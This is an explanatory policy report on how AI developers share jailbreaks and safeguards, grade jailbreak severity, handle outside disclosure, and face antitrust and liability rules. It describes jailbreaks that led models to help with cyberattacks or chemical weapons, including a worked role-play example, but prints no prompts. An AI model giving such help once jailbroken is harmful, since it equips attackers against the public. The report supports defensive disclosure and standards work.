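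Misuse safeguards have had a big advantage over alignment research in competing for money inside a company, because executives can see the revenue they bring in. They let Anthropic sell Fable, for example, while alignment research rarely led so directly to a sale. In the index, no company got better than a D+ for its work on keeping very advanced AI under control, while the best grade for dealing with current harms was a B-. GPT-6.1 may have changed this, since OpenAI now knows that poor alignment can stop a launch.

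The people who do this work are harder to share than the tools. Anthropic moved staff to cyber safeguards before Fable's launch, but it has not said how many of them had been working on alignment.

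## Can rivals share safeguards and standards while they compete?

AI developers can share work on safeguards while they compete, and the largest American ones already exchange jailbreaks privately. Common standards are harder to agree on because a standard can affect which companies' models look safe and which may be sold.

### What the companies exchange

Rival developers share safeguards and standards mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the dangers of the most advanced models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as a group trying to manipulate or break into models,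 and dangerous capabilities such as skill at designing weapons.

The agreement also limits what members may do with the information. A company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival may use it to train its model, improve its classifiers or design tests, but only for safety and security. If Meta reported a jailbreak that worked on Muse Spark, Anthropic could train its own classifier to catch the attack, but could not use the report to persuade a bank that Claude was safer. The restriction gives Meta less reason to keep the jailbreak to itself.

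Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could be harmless or dangerous. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether all six contribute or some mostly receive information.

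Information about malicious users is harder to share. Someone banned from ChatGPT can open a Gemini account the same afternoon, so a warning from OpenAI to Google might prevent more harm than another classifier would. The agreement lets members share information about people who attack or manipulate models, but it is less clear that it covers a customer who asks directly about nerve agents. Since nearly everyone whose request triggers a classifier is innocent, a shared blacklist could shut a harmless chemist out of six companies' products.

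Companies share their methods and detectors unevenly. Meta and OpenAI give away some detectors. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes members' protections and their known limitations in general terms. In July 2026, Microsoft joined Nvidia, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promised to build and share open tools, according to Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

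Anthropic has published a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests that Fable's classifiers should block. Anthropic blocks ransomware requests outright, and blocks professional security testing until it can better check who is asking. Debugging and routine repairs should get through. A rival could copy these rules but would still have to build the classifier. Anthropic has a security reason to keep its classifier private, since an attacker with a copy could test jailbreaks on it for weeks without anyone noticing.

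### Grading a jailbreak

Companies that exchange jailbreaks need to know which ones matter most. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to score software flaws. The proposed system grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

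These criteria resemble those in a draft that Anthropic published in the summer, after the Fable 5 suspension. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners worked on the draft. Meta belongs to the Forum but was not a named collaborator. The draft covers only jailbreaks for cyberattacks. It also scores how easily an attacker could find the technique.

Suppose a researcher finds a form of role-play that gets a closed model to write working attacks on web software. Anthropic's draft would treat it roughly as follows.

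| Criterion | What raises the score | The invented jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Helping attackers do things their existing tools can't | High, because it speeds up experts and no other public model gives the same help |
| Breadth | Working on many targets and kinds of attack | Medium, because it works on several kinds of web flaw but not on other software |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needing little effort or skill with AI models | Medium, because the user has to guide the model through several steps |
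| Discoverability | Being public or easy to find | Lowest, because the researcher needed months to find it and told only the developer |

The four scores add up to a total, which sets one of five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level represents a danger several times as great as the one below. Suppose the total puts this jailbreak at level 2. The developer can raise that level, for example if there is no quick fix, but can't lower it. If someone posts the technique online, the discoverability score rises to its maximum and the jailbreak might reach level 3.

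If a Chinese company then released an open-weight model that writes the same attacks without a jailbreak, the capability gain would fall to zero, and the draft's rules would put the jailbreak at level 0 for that reason alone. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

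Measuring severity this way helps a developer decide what to fix first. But it has the same weakness as Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold, because one careless release can lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at every other company. It also suits Anthropic, which says other public models could do everything in Amazon's report on Fable. If so, the jailbreak behind the suspension would probably have scored at or near zero.

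A severity score also leaves out how likely attackers are to use a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in CVSS and two later systems. One of these, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw. Developers could make similar estimates for jailbreaks if they pooled what they see in real use, but they would have to share more than they do now.

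### Reporting jailbreaks from outside

Independent researchers find many jailbreaks, but they often have no safe way to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI describe this problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Even the leading companies need such reports. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's scripted attacks, but someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.

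Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. These let users mark an answer as unsafe but not explain how they got it. SpaceXAI offers an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

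OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must gain admission to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss any jailbreak without the company's consent, even one it has fixed. It is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies grade the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see. They have a reason to grade low because they like to advertise that nobody has found a universal jailbreak.

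Anthropic runs a much more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, since Anthropic set up the open programme after the government had suspended Fable over a cyber jailbreak. That fits the timing, but there is also a good reason for more secrecy about weapons, because a software company can repair a flaw that a jailbreak exposes and there is no similar fix for a nerve agent recipe.

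Fear of lawsuits may also make companies reluctant to accept reports of jailbreaks. If a developer acknowledges a jailbreak and an attacker later uses it, the victims can show that the developer knew about it. Not replying to the report leaves less of a record for the company to explain in court.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes now. Non-disclosure agreements should still keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but let researchers warn governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a waiting period. Developers should publish their grading criteria and ideally allow appeals to an independent expert. Reporting programmes should run all year and cover both weapons and cyberattacks. Developers should also routinely exchange jailbreaks and fixes, and disclose how much they use the Forum's channel to do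 so.

One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports from vetted researchers, grade them by one set of criteria, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, the researcher could publish and collect a reward funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each company took to fix its models.

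Cybersecurity has had a shared way to report flaws since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center in the United States began passing reports of software flaws to the companies concerned. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the centre's process. The tool depends on developers agreeing to take part.

The clearinghouse would reduce the incentive to ignore a report, since customers and officials could see which companies were slow to respond. Gleave has some interest in the outcome, because FAR.AI tests models for developers, but the current programmes' own rules show their problems. More seriously, a store of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals and hostile governments. The proposal also works poorly for open-weight models, because a waiting period doesn't protect copies that people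 have already downloaded.

### A common test for biological safeguards

Individual jailbreaks reveal little about whether a company's safeguards are adequate overall. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations for judging whether safeguards in that area are adequate.

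Two proposals would make companies' safeguards easier to compare. First, developers would test their safeguards on shared sets of questions and publish the results for each kind of biological risk, along with how many harmless requests the safeguards block. Second, they would report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do once that happens.

The third recommendation is to report on each major version of a product instead of once per model. A single result per model would hide differences between versions, such as Muse Spark in Meta's own assistant and the downloaded weights, and attackers could look for the weakest one.

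Under two more recommendations, developers would specify how much stronger their safeguards must become as a model gets better at helping with biological weapons, even before it reaches the next danger threshold, and explain how they reassess safeguards when someone finds a new weakness. The last two are meant to protect legitimate science by giving vetted researchers wider access and monitoring their use more closely in return. Anthropic already gives vetted researchers wider access through its programme for life scientists.

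The GovAI report acknowledges that today's tests mostly examine the model and neglect other protections, such as account checks and monitoring after release. It outlines a way to combine all these protections into "safeguard levels", each adequate against a certain kind of attacker. These levels would be more informative than FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which a model either passes or fails, but they would be harder to apply. A tester can try 1,500 jailbreaks in a few days, but judging how well a company vets biologists requires access to the company's records.

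### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, such as fixing prices. Sharing a jailbreak with a rival does not obviously restrain trade. An agreement by six companies not to sell any model without weapons classifiers is legally riskier, because it would limit what customers can buy. Such pacts deserve suspicion, because companies that compete on safeguards may all earn more if they agree to drop the safeguards, as in the two-firm game.

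The Forum says it designed its channel to comply with antitrust law, and members have exchanged jailbreaks through it without a special exemption. The law has therefore not prevented this kind of sharing, though uncertainty about what it allows may have made companies more cautious. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, asked Congress in June for clearer guidance on what companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

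On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), the bill would create a safe harbour for AI companies that, in good faith, share threat information and coordinate defences against defined national security risks. Rules against price-fixing and monopolisation would still apply. Both senators presented the bill mainly as a defence against the theft of American technology, especially by China.

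A shared collection of jailbreaks would probably fit that description, but a pact to delay new models might not, since it would go well beyond exchanging warnings. A narrow exemption is safer for customers because companies couldn't use it to hide an agreement to spend less or charge more, but it would do little for developers who want to slow down together.

The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators also tried in September to put an AI antitrust exemption into the defence bill. A new Congress convenes in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that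 has not passed by then.

### What the law already requires

Neither California nor the European Union requires developers to install a particular safeguard. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report certain serious incidents to the state. A developer that commits to weapons classifiers in its framework can't quietly remove them, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, probably far less than a company of Anthropic's size could save by removing its classifiers.

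The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with weapons and large cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to protections robust enough to withstand jailbreaks, but they choose the protections themselves. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon signed in 2025. Meta declined, citing legal uncertainty, although the Act still applies to it.

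Meeting these requirements on paper doesn't guarantee much protection. METR (2025) published a safety policy template based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Meta and four other developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The frameworks still had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

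When one company releases an open-weight model, it can also reduce another company's security duties. An earlier template from METR (2025) requires strong protection against theft of a model's weights, but exempts models that are less capable than some open-weight model already on the market. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws, but a draft federal bill would override all three states' rules on model development for three years, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI.

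### What the companies want

Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also proposes wider "know your customer" checks, like those banks carry out. Companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power, or give special access to dangerous capabilities, would have to find out who the customer is, who controls that customer, and whether its later activity suggests misuse. Microsoft also wants countries to agree on a minimum standard for these checks, so that criminals can't go where the rules are loosest.

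Microsoft would have to carry out many of these checks itself, since it is one of the largest sellers of cloud computing. Smaller cloud companies might find the checks more burdensome.

The best argument against mandatory testing is that officials may not act on the results. Government testers judged Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong, and the Commerce Department still suspended the model. Microsoft could reply that this happened without a law on AI testing. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would have given Anthropic grounds to contest the suspension. The design of the law would therefore matter as much as the testing. So would the number of qualified testers, because a long queue would delay careful developers as well as careless ones.

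OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favour common standards but emphasise different things. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability, for stronger public bodies to evaluate models before release, and for governments to impose security requirements on companies that host models as well as those that build them. Anthropic has concentrated on transparency rules and a scale for grading jailbreaks. Google also worked on the scale, but its refusal to open a reporting programme for jailbreaks limits how much outsiders can contribute.

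Standards that developers write for themselves may require only what they already do. A shared grading scale would still help customers and officials compare companies that now describe their safeguards in different terms. It would help much more if someone other than the developer did the grading.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believes that competition and legal liability give companies enough incentive to make their models safe. Liability has an advantage over detailed rules because a company that has to pay for harm can choose the cheapest way to prevent it. Companies also take the threat of liability seriously. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, and withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start.

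But liability works only if victims can prove their case and the company can pay. In the two-firm game, where customers prefer a model without safeguards, a firm invests in safeguards only if it expects to pay more than 9 in damages for omitting them. If the harm is 30 and courts hold the firm responsible one time in five, it expects to pay only 6, so it omits them. A catastrophic attack could also cost more than any developer owns. Competition for customers doesn't make up for weak liability, because most customers gain nothing when a model refuses to help a terrorist.

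It is especially difficult to prove that an attacker used one of Meta's open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers may have records of the attacker's conversation, but if the attacker runs Muse Spark Open at home, there may be nothing to connect the attack to Meta.

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm without proof of carelessness, so a company would gain less by avoiding knowledge of its model's weaknesses. Victims would still have to show that the model contributed to the harm. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that the approach might not work, could discourage open-source development, and might push AI companies into their own customers' businesses. Liability is best used to supplement rules on safeguards, since it gives companies a reason to deal with dangers the rules missed.

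### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Critics such as David Sacks accuse leading AI companies of regulatory capture, meaning shaping rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out. There is some basis for this. Testing, paperwork and customer checks cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than Microsoft. Microsoft also wants governments to build on practices already emerging across the industry, which are largely those of the biggest firms. A rule requiring classifiers around every powerful model would effectively forbid open-weight releases, which are a source of cheap competition for companies that sell access to their models.

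A rule can prevent harm even if it benefits the companies that propose it. Rules can also spare smaller companies, as SB 53 does by reserving its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Any start-up can use the free detectors from Meta and OpenAI.

Critics have a stronger case against rules that prescribe a method than against rules that require a result. A law that required a large compliance department would help the companies that already have one, while a small developer could meet a required level of resistance to jailbreaks in whatever way was cheapest. Open-weight developers would still be at a disadvantage under a rule about results, but that disadvantage would reflect their weaker protections.

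### Models outside the agreement

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers, but an agreement among its current members does not cover SpaceXAI or any Chinese company. An attacker refused by all six could turn to Grok 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which FAR.AI found easy to jailbreak.

Foreign developers can also copy the capabilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Meserole warned Congress that this transfers the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards, and that releasing the new model openly then makes those abilities available to anyone. A safeguard that detects large-scale copying might therefore prevent later misuse of a model that the original developer doesn't control. Sharing signs of such copying is one of the clearest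 uses for the Banks–Schiff exemption.

An agreement among American firms would still give defenders time when those firms' models are well ahead. Microsoft argues that governments and industry should use the interval between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers could target. If an American model can find serious software flaws a year before any open-weight model can, defenders have a year to repair them. A lead of that length is less useful against biological weapons, because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer to put in place than software repairs do.

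Customer checks at cloud companies could cover some people who use foreign models. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most individuals own, so many users rent it, often from American firms that belong to the Forum. But these checks don't cover people who have enough hardware of their own, and Muse Spark Open, a Forum member's model, runs on two desktop computers.
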